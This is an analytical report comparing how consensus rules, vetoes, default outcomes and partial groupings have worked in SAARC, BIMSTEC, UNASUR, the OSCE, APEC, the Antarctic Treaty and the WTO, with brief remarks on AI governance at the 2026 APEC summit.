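At the same 2014 summit, Modi offered the region a communications satellite. Pakistan eventually withdrew from the project, and India and Pakistan give different reasons for the withdrawal. India dropped "SAARC" from the name, built the satellite itself and launched it as the South Asia Satellite in May 2017. Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka took part.

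The satellite succeeded more easily than the roads because it required little of any country but India. India paid for it, controlled it, and could assign transmission capacity to each country that wanted some. No participant had to change its customs law or admit foreign trucks. Pakistan's absence reduced the number of users but did not make the satellite less useful to the rest.

The arrangement also suited India, which could offer a gift on its own terms instead of negotiating over a shared asset. Small neighbors that worry about depending on India might see this as a drawback of bypassing SAARC.

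### BIMSTEC, a second organization without Pakistan

The Bay of Bengal Initiative for Multi-Sectoral Technical and Economic Cooperation (BIMSTEC) has seven members: Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, Myanmar, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Thailand. It dates from 1997, before SAARC's present paralysis, but India began to promote it strongly after the attack at Uri in September 2016. A month later, India invited BIMSTEC's leaders instead of SAARC's to a summit it hosted in Goa for the BRICS group of large emerging economies.

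BIMSTEC's leaders have held three summits since SAARC's last one: in Kathmandu in 2018, by video from Colombo in 2022, and in Bangkok in April 2025. At the Colombo summit they signed a charter, which entered into force in 2024. It requires consensus for decisions and calls for a summit every two years. In Bangkok the members signed an agreement on maritime transport. This is clear progress compared with SAARC, and BIMSTEC made it even though any member can veto a decision.

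BIMSTEC's earlier record makes it harder to credit Pakistan's absence for the change after 2016. From BIMSTEC's founding to the end of 2014, its leaders met three times, while SAARC's met nine times with Pakistan as a member. If excluding a rival were enough, BIMSTEC should have been the more active organization from the start. The change after 2016 coincided with greater interest from India, BIMSTEC's largest member, partly because India had given up on SAARC.

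BIMSTEC's trade record is also weak. The members signed a framework for a free trade area in 2004 but still had no final agreement by the Bangkok summit 21 years later. Trade among them remains less than 10% of their total trade, roughly as in SAARC. Leaving Pakistan out removed the main obstacle to meetings between leaders but few of the obstacles to trade. India is cautious about opening its market, Myanmar is in a civil war, and more than a million Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live in Bangladesh.

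### UNASUR and the post nobody could fill

The Union of South American Nations (UNASUR) shows that opt-outs can't resolve every disagreement. All twelve South American states belonged to it, and its 2008 treaty required consensus. The treaty let a member exempt itself from all or part of a common policy, even indefinitely, but a member could not opt out of the choice of a secretary-general, because whoever held the post had to serve all twelve.

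Ernesto Samper, a former president of Colombia, left his post as secretary general of the Union of South American Nations (UNASUR) in January 2017. Argentina nominated the diplomat José Octavio Bordón to replace him, and Venezuela objected. The members could not agree on anyone else, so the post stayed empty. In April 2018 Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Peru suspended their participation, and most members later withdrew. Ecuador, which hosted the secretariat, left in 2019 and asked for the building back.

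The vacancy prompted the collapse but was not its deepest cause. By 2017 several South American countries had replaced left-wing presidents with conservatives who wanted to isolate Venezuela's government, and these countries might have left over something else. Still, a simple rule for filling the post could have prevented the vacancy. SAARC has kept the same post filled by alphabetical rotation through a much more dangerous rivalry.

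In March 2019 eight governments founded a successor to UNASUR, the Forum for the Progress of South America, or Prosur, without Venezuela. It had no treaty and no permanent secretariat. Its founders agreed easily because most of them had similar politics, but this also made the forum depend on their winning the next elections. Chile's new president, Gabriel Boric, suspended Chile's participation in 2022. Brazil, again under Lula, rejoined UNASUR in 2023, but its return alone could not restore the organization. A group that leaves out its political opponents may have trouble surviving when they win power in a member state.

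### When a smaller group is enough

Whether a smaller group can succeed depends largely on who gets the benefits and who can cause the harm. Philippart, in *Defragmenting the Single Market through ‘Enhanced Cooperation’*, separates club goods, which a group can reserve for its members, from public goods, which outsiders enjoy too. Satellite capacity and a patent that covers 25 countries are both club goods. Outsiders have a reason to join a group that provides a club good, but they can benefit from a public good without joining, so the only pressure on them comes from their reputation and the risk of isolation on other subjects.

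A group can provide some public goods without everyone's help. The loan to Ukraine may make Hungary safer without costing Hungary anything, but 24 governments could still raise the whole sum. Other goods require everyone, because the result depends on the least careful participant. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link case in 1983. His example was a low-lying island where each resident maintains a stretch of the sea wall. Floodwater comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

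Suppose three states, A, B and C, each take a level of care between 0 and 1 against some danger. A and B take 0.9 and C takes 0.2. If protection depends on the average, it is

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.67

If it depends on the minimum, it is 0.2.

| Care taken by A, B and C | Protection by average | Protection by minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.2 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.5 |

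If A and B agree to be perfectly careful, protection rises slightly in the average case and not at all in the minimum case. If care takes a lot of effort, A and B may even have reason to do less in the minimum case, since any care above 0.2 adds no protection. When A and B can keep a benefit to themselves, they have a level of 0.9 whatever C does.

Many dangers fall between the average and the minimum. If each state's number is the chance that it gets through the year without an accident that would harm everyone, and the accidents are independent, the chance of a safe year is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.16. Perfect care by A and B would raise it to 0.2. Their effort helps, but no agreement between the two of them can raise the chance above C's own 0.2.

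Polio is close to a weakest-link problem. India recorded its last case of wild polio in January 2011, but it has had to keep vaccinating because the virus kept circulating in Pakistan and Afghanistan. A health agreement among the other SAARC members could improve surveillance and share the cost of vaccines, but those countries would still need to vaccinate.

In the minimum case, C gets the full benefit of any extra care it takes. If it moves from 0.2 to 0.3, its own protection rises by 0.1, compared with 0.03 in the average case. If C stays at 0.2 anyway, it probably lacks the money or skill to do better, or thinks the danger is small, so the weakest link is not necessarily a free rider. A and B would also gain 0.1 each from C's improvement, so they might do better to pay for it than to spend more at home. This is reasonable if C is poor and friendly. But if C is a rival, A and B would be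 giving money or technology to a government whose gains they count as losses, and C may suspect that their experts are spies.

### Fragmentation, lost pressure and the pull of a working group

Critics of going ahead worry that members will end up under different rules and drift apart. IPRinfo's *Abusing Enhanced Cooperation* warned that misuse of the procedure could promote disintegration, and gave the European patent as its main example. Italy and Spain stayed out, mainly because of the choice of languages, and the others went ahead over their objections.

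Philippart, who works on the single market at the European Commission, replies that a partial agreement can reduce fragmentation. If twenty countries adopt one rule and seven keep their own, companies face eight sets of rules instead of 27. This comparison is fair when the realistic alternative is no agreement at all, but less so if a few more months of bargaining would have produced one rule for everybody. The last-resort condition does little to prevent countries from going ahead too early, since Philippart also notes that deciding whether it has been met is ultimately political.

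The patent has turned out better than its critics feared. Italy later joined, and the European Patent Office's *Legal framework* lists Spain and Croatia as the only EU members still outside. But the group took a long time to deliver the patent because its members needed a separate treaty to create a patent court, and ratification took ten years.

The Schengen area is a stronger example of a group that drew others in. Five governments started it in 1985 outside the European treaties, and the EU later absorbed it into its own law. Outsiders tend to notice a benefit like crossing borders without passport checks.

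Sometimes the threat of forming a smaller group is enough to make objecting governments agree. Philippart credits it with getting reluctant governments to accept the European arrest warrant in 2002 and common rules on energy taxes in 2003. The arrest warrant is weak evidence for this, because the governments negotiated it in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when refusing would have been hard anyway. In both cases the holdouts also wanted to stay close to the group, whereas a government that considers the group hostile may welcome being left out.

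Activity can also move to the countries that stay out. When participating countries got a common prosecutor for fraud against the EU budget, criminals committing value-added tax fraud had a reason to move to countries outside the scheme. Philippart counts this as a further incentive to join, which makes sense because the country that attracts the fraud loses tax revenue. With a weakest-link risk, the same shift endangers everyone. If strict rules in A and B drive risky work to C, it ends up where the least care is taken, and C may welcome it if it is profitable.

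The loss of pressure on holdouts is easier to see in South Asia. When India needed SAARC to open roads and markets, it had some reason to bargain with Pakistan. The smaller agreements have reduced that need, and Pakistan can't easily join them. BIMSTEC's charter limits membership to states that border the Bay of Bengal or depend on it for trade, and new members need the consent of all existing ones. Pakistan has no coast on the bay, and India could veto its application even if it were eligible. Spain, by contrast, could join the European patent by notifying the Council and the Commission and accepting the rules.

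## Powers that can be used without fresh agreement

Members may not need to exclude an objector if it agreed, in calmer years, to the power they want to use. A *standing mandate* is a power that members grant in advance to a secretariat, an inspector or a minority of members, who can use it later without fresh consensus. For example, ABACC's secretariat can send out inspectors on its own authority.

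The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has had to rely on such powers under much worse conditions. It grew out of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a Cold War forum for the two blocs. Its 57 participating states include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and nearly all its decisions require consensus. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both countries sat in the same council, each with a veto. The OSCE's largest field mission lost its mandate within five weeks, but other work continued over Russia's objections.

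### How the Moscow Mechanism works

The Moscow Mechanism, which members adopted in 1991, lets a minority of them send experts to investigate human rights in another member state. OSCE's *Moscow mechanism* gives the rules. The number of states it takes depends on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | States needed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| A state invites experts to its own territory | 1 | Preferably within three weeks |
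| A state has not invited experts within ten days of a request, or their visit has not resolved the issue | 6 | Within two weeks |
| A state considers the threat to human rights in another "particularly serious" | 10 | Within two weeks |

An investigation that the target opposes goes through these steps:

1. The requesting states choose an expert from a standing list.
2. The target state has six days to add an expert of its own. If it does, the two experts have eight days to agree on a third, and if they fail, an official chooses. If the target does nothing, the original expert works alone.
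3. The report is due two weeks after the last appointment, and the target has another two weeks to comment.
4. The report goes on the agenda of the Permanent Council, where the members' ambassadors meet. The council discusses it but does not have to adopt it.

A government's refusal at any of these steps does not stop the work. A government that ignores the procedure loses its say over who investigates, and one that dislikes the report cannot block it by withholding a vote. In cases that concern it, a government can exclude at most two of the experts appointed by each other state, so it cannot empty the list. The requesting states pay, so a dispute over the OSCE's budget does not stop them. Benedek (2025), in *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE*, concludes that no state can block the procedure at any point.

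But a state can keep the experts out of its territory. Russia and Belarus have refused to cooperate, so the experts have had to work from witness interviews, reports by human rights groups, and satellite images.

### Eight investigations since 2022

Members used the mechanism nine times in its first three decades and have used it eight times since the invasion, according to the list in ODIHR's *Human dimension mechanism*. (ODIHR is the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights, the OSCE's human rights office, which keeps the list of experts.)

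| Date | States requesting | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 45 | Effects of Russia's invasion on people in Ukraine |
| June 2022 | 45 | The same, for the following months |
| July 2022 | 38 | Human rights in Russia |
| March 2023 | 38 | Human rights in Belarus |
| March 2023 | 45 | Transfer and deportation of Ukrainian children |
| February 2024 | 45 | Detention of Ukrainian civilians by Russia |
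| July 2025 | 41 | Russia's treatment of Ukrainian prisoners of war |
| January 2026 | 23 | Georgia's record since spring 2024 |

The United States joined the first six requests but not the last two. Both investigations went ahead without it, because the threshold is so low that the mechanism does not depend on any one power.

In the five cases about the war, Ukraine agreed to the investigation and chose the three experts. Bílková and Šteinerte (2025), in *A New Era for the OSCE Moscow Mechanism*, describe the four missions they served on. The experts for the first began work on 14 March 2022 and delivered their report on 4 April. They found widespread violations of the laws of war and of human rights, most of them by Russia, and concluded that some were probably war crimes or crimes against humanity. The deadline left them too little time to examine the killings at Bucha in depth, so the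 same states requested another report. Later missions found that Russia had unlawfully deported thousands of Ukrainian children and detained thousands of civilians.

Most of the follow-up has happened outside the OSCE, where Russia has no veto over it. Bílková and Šteinerte note that the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine has taken account of the missions' work. After a 2020 report on Belarus recommended holding officials accountable, 19 states backed a group of human rights organizations that collects evidence for prosecutions. Benedek also credits a 1993 report with helping to bring about the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. He wrote or co-wrote three of the later reports, so he is not a neutral judge of their influence, but others can check these results.

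Joint follow-up within the OSCE is nearly impossible because it requires consensus, and the reports are not binding. Experts listed unlawful detention of civilians among Russia's violations in April 2022, and two years later another mission was investigating the same practice. Even a cooperative government may reject the result. Georgia received the expert in February 2026 and arranged meetings with its prime minister and other senior officials, according to InterPressNews, but it then disputed the report's accuracy. In March, 24 states called on Georgia to carry out the recommendations in full (UK government's *OSCE Moscow Mechanism Report on Georgia* (2026)).

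### Consensus minus one

The members created a different exception in Prague in January 1992. If a state is responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments, the others can act without its consent, but only through political measures taken outside its territory. Diplomats call this rule "consensus minus one". That July the members used it to suspend Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia. Yugoslavia returned in November 2000, after President Slobodan Milošević fell from power.

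Consensus minus one takes away only the accused state's veto. Yugoslavia could be suspended because all the other members, including Russia, allowed it. Russia would be much harder to suspend, because its ally Belarus could block the decision alone. According to Benedek, only Russia and Belarus criticized the first report on Ukraine when the Permanent Council discussed it in April 2022. The Moscow Mechanism avoids this problem because ten states can start an investigation even if the other 47 oppose it.

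Suspending Yugoslavia also limited the organization's access to the country. In 1993 Yugoslavia refused to let the organization's monitors stay in Kosovo and two other regions while it remained suspended, and a human rights investigation failed that year because Yugoslavia would not cooperate. The organization was back in Kosovo by late 1998, while Yugoslavia was still suspended. It decided to open a mission to Yugoslavia in January 2001, two months after the country's return, according to the Nautilus Institute (2011). In *Consensus or Collapse?*, a policy brief on the OSCE's finances, Kantaria (2026) advises against suspending members because the organization would stop being a place where all of them can talk.

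### Projects that willing donors pay for

Some OSCE work does not depend on the common budget because individual governments pay for it. ODIHR began monitoring violations in Ukraine right after the invasion, put monitors on the ground in May 2022, and has published reports roughly every six months since June 2022. Governments funded this through voluntary contributions to a fund for rapid monitoring missions. ODIHR already had a general mandate to monitor human rights, so it mainly needed money rather than permission.

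Donor money also has to be renewed, but only by governments that want the work. Those governments, however, decide what gets done. Kantaria recommends that the OSCE raise more money this way but asks donors not to tie it to their own preferences. Donors may find that hard to accept, since they often give because they can choose the project. Members that cannot afford to give may also feel that the organization no longer works for them.

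### The monitoring mission that expired

The OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine began on 21 March 2014, three days after Russia annexed Crimea. Ukraine had asked for it and all 57 states agreed, as Interfax's *OSCE decides to shut down Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (2022) recounts. But the members had to renew its mandate every year. Russia refused to do so on 31 March 2022, as the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein reported in *Russia blocks mandate extension of OSCE monitoring mission to Ukraine* (2022), and the mandate ran out at midnight. Four weeks later the OSCE announced that it would close the mission. On 30 June it announced the closure of its other field operation in Ukraine, again because Russia would not renew that operation's mandate.

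Ukraine, the host, wanted the monitors to stay, but extending their mandate also required Russia's consent. A permanent mandate would have allowed the mission to keep working in Ukraine away from the front line, as ODIHR's monitors did. It would not have made the front line safe for the mission or freed the three staff members detained in Donetsk and Luhansk.

### The budget that did not

Russia also blocked the OSCE's budget, but the organization could still pay its staff. Its last budget before the invasion was €138.2 million, for 2021. When the members could not agree on another, the OSCE kept spending at the 2021 level in monthly installments, which it calls "provisional twelfths". Russia objected mainly to ODIHR's activities, while Armenia and Azerbaijan blocked the budget over their conflict in Nagorno-Karabakh, according to *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock*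 (Liechtenstein, 2026).

Kantaria argues, however, that the monthly installments of the old budget hindered long-term planning and threatened the organization's core work. A fixed sum also loses value as prices rise, by about 18 percent over five years at 4 percent inflation. A member that wants to weaken the organization can therefore partly succeed by blocking every new budget.

A member that wants an immediate cut gains nothing from a veto under this rule, because the old amount continues. In 2025 the United States demanded a cut of more than 10 percent and signaled that it might leave the OSCE if it did not get one. The threat worked, and on 19 March 2026 the members agreed on €123.1 million for the year, 10.9 percent less than in 2021. More than 100 of about 2,000 staff had to leave.

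The members agreed on the €123.2 million budget for 2027 on time, on 27 November 2026 (OSCE, 2026). Russia's envoy said that Russia had joined the consensus because the drafters listened to its remarks, and that spending on the human rights institutions would stay at the 2026 level (Mamrov, 2026, *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро*). Russia thus got some of what it wanted, though far less than it got by closing the mission.

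### The same veto under two defaults

Renewing the mission's mandate and adopting a new budget both needed Russia's consent. Without agreement, the mandate lapsed, while the old budget continued in a reduced form. The comparison isn't perfect, because Russia may have cared more about removing observers from a war than about bankrupting the OSCE. A simple example can change the default and keep everything else the same.

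Suppose a body of ten members decides by consensus and sends observers to a border. Each year the mission brings nine members a benefit of 2 each, or 18 in all, and the tenth a loss of 3. Every January the members decide whether to continue it.

| | Mission ends unless renewed | Mission continues unless ended |
|---|---|---|
| What needs consensus | Renewing it | Ending it |
| Who can block that | The tenth member | Any of the other nine |
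| Result if they don't agree | Observers leave | Observers stay |
| What the tenth member can charge for its consent | Between 3 and 18 a year | Nothing |

If the mission ends unless renewed, the nine would give up as much as 18 to keep it, and the tenth would accept anything above 3. They might settle on 10, which would leave the tenth member with a gain of 7 a year from a mission it dislikes, and it could ask again the following January. If the mission continues unless ended, the tenth would have to give the other nine 18 to avoid a loss of 3, so it has no reason to try.

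When rivals can strike a bargain, the observers stay under either default, and the default determines only who must compensate the other side. But rivals often fail to strike such bargains because each counts the other's gain as a loss, and then the default determines whether there is a mission at all.

A mission that never expires may outlive its purpose, and a single member that supports it can keep it going. The ten members could deal with this by letting a two-thirds majority end it. The objector would then need six others on its side, which it might well find if the mission had become useless. The members could also renew the mission every five years instead of every year, which would give the objector fewer chances to close it.

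### Why a state would agree to such a power

A government that expects others to use a power against it has good reason to refuse it or to insist on an expiry date. The OSCE's history supports this objection. In 2014, when relations were already bad, Russia accepted monitors in Ukraine only under a mandate that it could later let lapse. It seems very unlikely that Russia would have agreed to the Moscow Mechanism that year.

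It did not have to, because the mechanism already existed. Security and Human Rights Monitor, a news site that follows the OSCE, notes that the members adopted it in September and October 1991, while the Soviet Union was dissolving. Consensus minus one followed about four months later. Relations between East and West were unusually good, and few governments could have known who would investigate whom thirty years later. Estonia and Moldova soon used the mechanism to have their own laws on citizenship and minorities reviewed. ODIHR's list also includes a 1999 request from Russia about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, though Benedek notes that no report exists and that others count it only as a request for information.

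This reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that rivals can be bound by powers they accepted before they became rivals again, but not that they would accept new ones now. The power was also modest, since it can produce only a report. Even in 1991, governments would probably have scrutinized a right to impose sanctions or enter a military base more closely.

Once members have granted a permanent power, though, they cannot easily take it back. Russia and Belarus now call the Moscow Mechanism outdated, but to abolish it they would need a consensus of all 57 states, including the ones that keep using it.

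## The United States, China and Russia in consensus bodies they share

The OSCE includes the United States and Russia but not China. All three belong to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), the Antarctic Treaty and the World Trade Organization (WTO), where each can block decisions. These bodies have kept making decisions while relations among the three governments worsened, so their records show which kinds of proposal can still be adopted.

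### APEC's voluntary commitments

APEC, founded in 1989, has 21 members around the Pacific. It calls them "economies" because Hong Kong and Taiwan take part separately from China. Its leaders meet every year and decide by consensus, but members are free to ignore what the leaders adopt. *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (APEC, 2026) reaffirmed the group's "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles". A government that dislikes a passage can therefore let it through and not act on it, instead of vetoing it.

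APEC also lets some members go further than the rest. Since 2001 it has allowed "pathfinder" initiatives, which a group of willing members starts and others may join later. One of them, begun in 2007, led to a certification scheme for companies that send personal data across borders. The United States and Japan joined, but China and Russia did not. In 2022 participants set up a separate forum for a version open to countries outside the region. The separate forum also let them change that version without the consent of APEC members that had stayed out.

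Governments can fail to agree even on a voluntary text. In November 2018, APEC leaders met in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, and parted without a joint declaration for the first time since their summits began in 1993. The United States and China had been raising tariffs on each other's goods since the summer. The United States wanted the text to oppose unfair trade practices and support changes at the WTO, which China took as an attack on its own policies. Papua New Guinea, as host, instead issued a chair's statement, which needs no consensus. As at ASEAN's 2012 meeting in Phnom Penh, the disputed wording would have required no government to act, but China would have been endorsing a criticism of itself.

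### What the leaders adopted in Shenzhen

The leaders did agree on a text in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026, with Xi Jinping in the chair and Trump and Putin present. The text avoids one of the subjects that had caused trouble in 2018. According to *(Update) APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year* (2026), it mentions neither the WTO nor the multilateral trading system. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told reporters that she had pressed for active work on WTO reform.

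Before the APEC summit, China's foreign ministry said it expected a "Shenzhen Declaration" and practical results on subjects including AI (*China erwartet Verabschiedung von Shenzhen-Erklärung von APEC-Staats- und -Regierungschefs* (2026)). The leaders published a "Shenzhen Outlook" instead, and officials did not explain the change of title, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *APEC联合宣言一改惯例改称《展望》 重申维护供应链韧性* (2026). APEC (2026) still lists the text as the leaders' declaration on its website. Neither title would make the text legally binding, but the less formal one may have made it easier for some members to consent.

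The leaders commended the APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, which they had adopted a year earlier in Gyeongju, South Korea. They also encouraged, but did not require, members to address data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of "digital and emerging technologies". The Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), names artificial intelligence in the sentence about misuse, while the English version does not. English is APEC's working language, so members probably negotiated the vaguer English wording.

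The leaders also endorsed a separate text on technology and jobs, APEC's *Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2026). It covers training, digital access, help for small companies and workers' rights, but not testing powerful AI models, reporting accidents or limiting what developers may build. APEC's working group on human resources, whose officials deal with employment, will handle the follow-up and report through the senior officials' annual review of economic and technical cooperation.

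Trump and Xi disagreed openly about AI at the APEC summit. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Both could accept a statement on jobs and training. Their speeches don't prove that either removed stronger language, because APEC is an economic forum and might have chosen these subjects anyway. The two presidents also have a bilateral channel on AI, where the other 19 members have no veto.

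Removing the other members' vetoes does not help much, though, when the remaining governments want different things. Trump, Xi and Putin held a three-way meeting in Shenzhen and issued a joint statement, but this smaller group did not produce firmer commitments. *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the statement sets out general principles but no specific measures to reduce nuclear risks or end the war in Ukraine. According to Zhu, Trump wanted to discuss nuclear disarmament, Putin wanted to end the war on Russian terms, and China was more interested in its economy and stability at home.

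### Revisions and new proposals in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty meetings can adopt binding measures, so a member risks more by letting a proposal pass there than in APEC. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the treaty in 1959, and China became a Consultative Party, a member with decision-making rights, in 1985. The Consultative Parties now meet every year.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina examined the 1,595 working papers submitted to these meetings from 1991 to 2025. They classified 366 as proposals to revise an existing arrangement or establish a new one, and recorded whether each led to a formal instrument, such as a measure or a management plan.

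| | Revisions | New proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 276 | 90 |
| Instrument at the meeting of submission | 80% | 38% |
| Recorded failure to agree | 2% | 7% |
| Instrument within two meetings (smaller sample) | 97% | 83% |

The first comparison shows a gap of 42 percentage points, but some of it comes from other differences between the papers. For example, if plans for particular sites pass easily and most of them are revisions, revisions will do well partly because of their subject. Adjusting for the period, the route through the agenda and whether the paper concerned a site reduced the gap to 28 points, with a 95 percent interval from 17 to 41.

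Many new proposals succeeded later. Among papers that asked for an instrument and had a clear outcome, the adjusted gap within two meetings was only 10 points (interval 1 to 20). Two other ways of classifying the papers gave gaps of 7.8 and 4.8 points, both with intervals that included zero. The evidence that new proposals take longer is therefore good, but the evidence that fewer eventually pass is weak. The smaller sample leaves out papers whose outcome was still unclear, which may make the process look faster than it is.

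Members rarely recorded an outright failure to agree. They deferred or referred 30 percent of the new proposals and accepted another 24 percent without adopting an instrument. Some of this is ordinary committee work, but a government that wants to stop a proposal can often ask for further study, so a count of recorded failures to agree would miss some of the blocking.

One explanation for the difference is that the old plan usually stays in force if members fail to agree on a revision, whereas a site or species goes without a new protection if the proposal for it fails. A revision may also require only a small change to something every member has already accepted.

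Van Elteren and Kleshnina give several other possible explanations. Many revisions follow reviews that the treaty system requires on a schedule. New proposals may be broader or set precedents, and only arrangements that have already passed can come up for revision. They also noticed the pattern in the records before they measured it, so it still needs testing on other records. Separately, they found that Russia expressed more disagreement in its statements after 2022, relative to other members. Those statements include reservations that blocked nothing, so the increase is not evidence that Russia used its veto more often.

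### Bargains that worked in Antarctica, and two that have not

The same study follows several proposals over the years, including two for large marine reserves. The reserves need approval from the commission that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean, which also works by consensus and has China, Russia and the United States as members.

The United States and New Zealand began formally proposing a reserve in the Ross Sea in 2012 and revised their proposals repeatedly. The changes satisfied China in 2015 and met Russia's remaining concerns in 2016, when the commission adopted the reserve. Relations between Russia and the United States were already poor by then, two years after Russia annexed Crimea.

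The sponsors also accepted that the reserve, which began in 2017, will expire after 35 years unless members reach a new consensus to keep it. As with the OSCE's monitors in Ukraine, an expiry date makes it easier for a reluctant member to consent but gives it another veto later. The reserve's term is far longer than the monitors' one-year mandate.

The proposal for a reserve off East Antarctica also dates from 2012 and originally covered seven areas. The sponsors had cut these to three by 2015, but the proposal was still a draft in 2025. Russia wanted a separate proposal for each area, and China questioned the baseline data. Separate proposals might allow one area to pass sooner, but they would also let a member accept one and block the other two. The comparison with the Ross Sea shows that sponsors can make large concessions and still not get every member's consent.

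The three countries reached a smaller agreement after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 China and Russia objected to a US proposal to expand two protected marine areas. The United States then revised the proposal to keep the original areas and set their upper boundary 20 meters below the surface. The fishing commission approved this version in 2023, and the treaty meeting adopted the two areas as a single merged area in 2024. Severe hostility over Ukraine therefore didn't prevent agreement on the protected areas, but the United States had to give up the expansion.

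A government can support revising an existing protection while opposing a new one, as China has done with the emperor penguin. In 2022 every other member of the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for the species, but China objected, so the committee could not recommend it. In 2025 China co-sponsored a revision of a 2008 plan for a single penguin colony at Amanda Bay, and the treaty meeting adopted it.

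China still considered the listing premature in 2026, and this time Russia supported China. The members agreed to discuss suitable protection again at their next meeting, which kept the subject on the agenda but gave the objectors another year without conceding anything.

### Agreements that the WTO's members cannot add to its rules

The WTO is a useful comparison, even though it is a global organization and the main objector in its best-known recent disputes over new agreements is India. It shows what happens when a large group of willing members needs the consent of those that stay out.

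WTO members that could not get deals across the whole organization have negotiated "plurilateral" agreements among themselves. Adding one to the WTO's rulebook requires a consensus of all members, including those that don't intend to join it. The largest aims to make investment in developing countries easier. Its 131 participants, which include China, make up 79 percent of the WTO's membership. They have proposed adding it to the rules twelve times since February 2024 and failed every time, at least once because India alone blocked it, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026).

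India argues that agreements among some members undermine a system meant for everyone and that investment lies outside the WTO's mandate. It would not have to join the agreement, so it probably objects more to the precedent than to the contents. If groups of members can add new subjects to the rulebook, a member that opposes those subjects loses the bargaining power it gets from blocking them, even if it is exempt from the new obligations.

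An agreement on electronic commerce, with 67 participants, has met the same obstacle. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, had agreed to act as its depositary, the official who keeps a treaty's text and receives the documents by which governments join. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States also objected to this in October 2026, arguing that she had no authority to do it for an agreement the WTO had not recognized, and that the EU disagreed. The participants could find another depositary, but the dispute shows that a group working outside an organization's rules can face objections even to routine services from the common secretariat.

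Changing how the WTO makes decisions would also take broad agreement, and some participants in the blocked investment agreement are wary of making partial agreements easier. Forty of them belong to a group of 64 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. In October that group proposed that partial agreements "must concern issues within the WTO mandate" and should not serve as a substitute when members fail to reach consensus. Trade β Blog finds this inconsistent, because India has used the mandate argument to block the investment agreement. But a small country may support one partial agreement and still want protection from later ones, especially if larger economies are likely to write them.

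There are some signs of progress. India submitted a paper in September on safeguards for partial agreements, which suggests it might accept some of them under conditions. According to WTO (2026), members discussed proposals from China, India and the United Kingdom in October, including on the role of such agreements. But several delegations were still asking for a mapping of where members agree, and smaller ones have complained about the number of meetings. The next general session on reform is due on 9 December.

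### Which proposals pass and which wait

Governments in these bodies agree most easily on voluntary texts and on revisions to existing arrangements. New binding limits are usually delayed, and those that pass tend to result from slow bargaining. Agreement on the Ross Sea reserve took four years and required an expiry date and changes for two reluctant members. The East Antarctic proposal had not produced a reserve after thirteen years.

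Rivalry among the three powers only partly explains why these bodies stall. When China objected to listing the emperor penguin, it was opposing most other members as well as the United States, and India has blocked the investment agreement even though China takes part in it. But rivalry can make even a voluntary text hard to agree on when the wording criticizes one of the powers, as happened in Port Moresby.

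If members don't agree on a new limit, there is usually no limit at all, so its supporters must weaken the proposal, offer something in return or try again next year. In Shenzhen the leaders could avoid that choice on AI by adopting a voluntary statement about jobs.

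## What the comparison shows and how far it carries over to AI

SAARC and APEC both contain rivals that can block a decision, but SAARC has stalled while APEC's leaders still meet every year. The table compares them with the other cases on the conditions that might explain the difference. The OSCE has three rows because failure to agree had a different consequence in each.

| Body | Decision rule | Rivals among the members | Flexible participation | If members don't agree | Result |
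|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAARC | Unanimity | India, Pakistan | Committees of some members, open to a veto | No summit, no new program | Stalled |
| Arab Maghreb Union | Unanimity of heads of state | Algeria, Morocco | Not tested | No decisions at all | Stalled |
| UNASUR | Consensus | Venezuela and its political opponents | Opt-outs from policies, not from appointments | Top post stays empty | Collapsed |
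| ASEAN | Consensus | None among the leading members since 1966 | Economic commitments only | Existing position continues | Active, weak on the South China Sea |
| SCO | Consensus | India, Pakistan, neither of them dominant | Not tested | No joint text | Meets, weak texts |
| BIMSTEC | Consensus | None, Pakistan is outside | The body is itself a smaller group | No new agreement | Meets, little progress on trade |
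| European Union | Majority in many fields | None | Enhanced cooperation | A smaller group may go ahead | Active |
| ABACC | Equal shares, no voting rule | Argentina and Brazil, main dispute settled | None, both must take part | Inspections continue | Active |
| OSCE monitors in Ukraine | Consensus every year | Russia, Ukraine | None | Mandate ends | Closed |
| OSCE budget | Consensus | Russia, Ukraine | Voluntary donations | Old amount continues | Work continues on less money |
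| OSCE Moscow Mechanism | Ten states are enough | Russia, Ukraine | Requesting states pay | Investigation goes ahead | Active, no access to Russia |
| APEC | Consensus on voluntary texts | United States, China, Russia | Pathfinder initiatives | No declaration | Active, few obligations |
| Antarctic Treaty | Consensus on binding measures | United States, China, Russia | Not tested | Old protections stay, new ones wait | Revisions pass, new limits are slow |
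| WTO | Consensus | United States, China | Partial agreements, open to a veto | Old rules continue | New agreements blocked, often by India |

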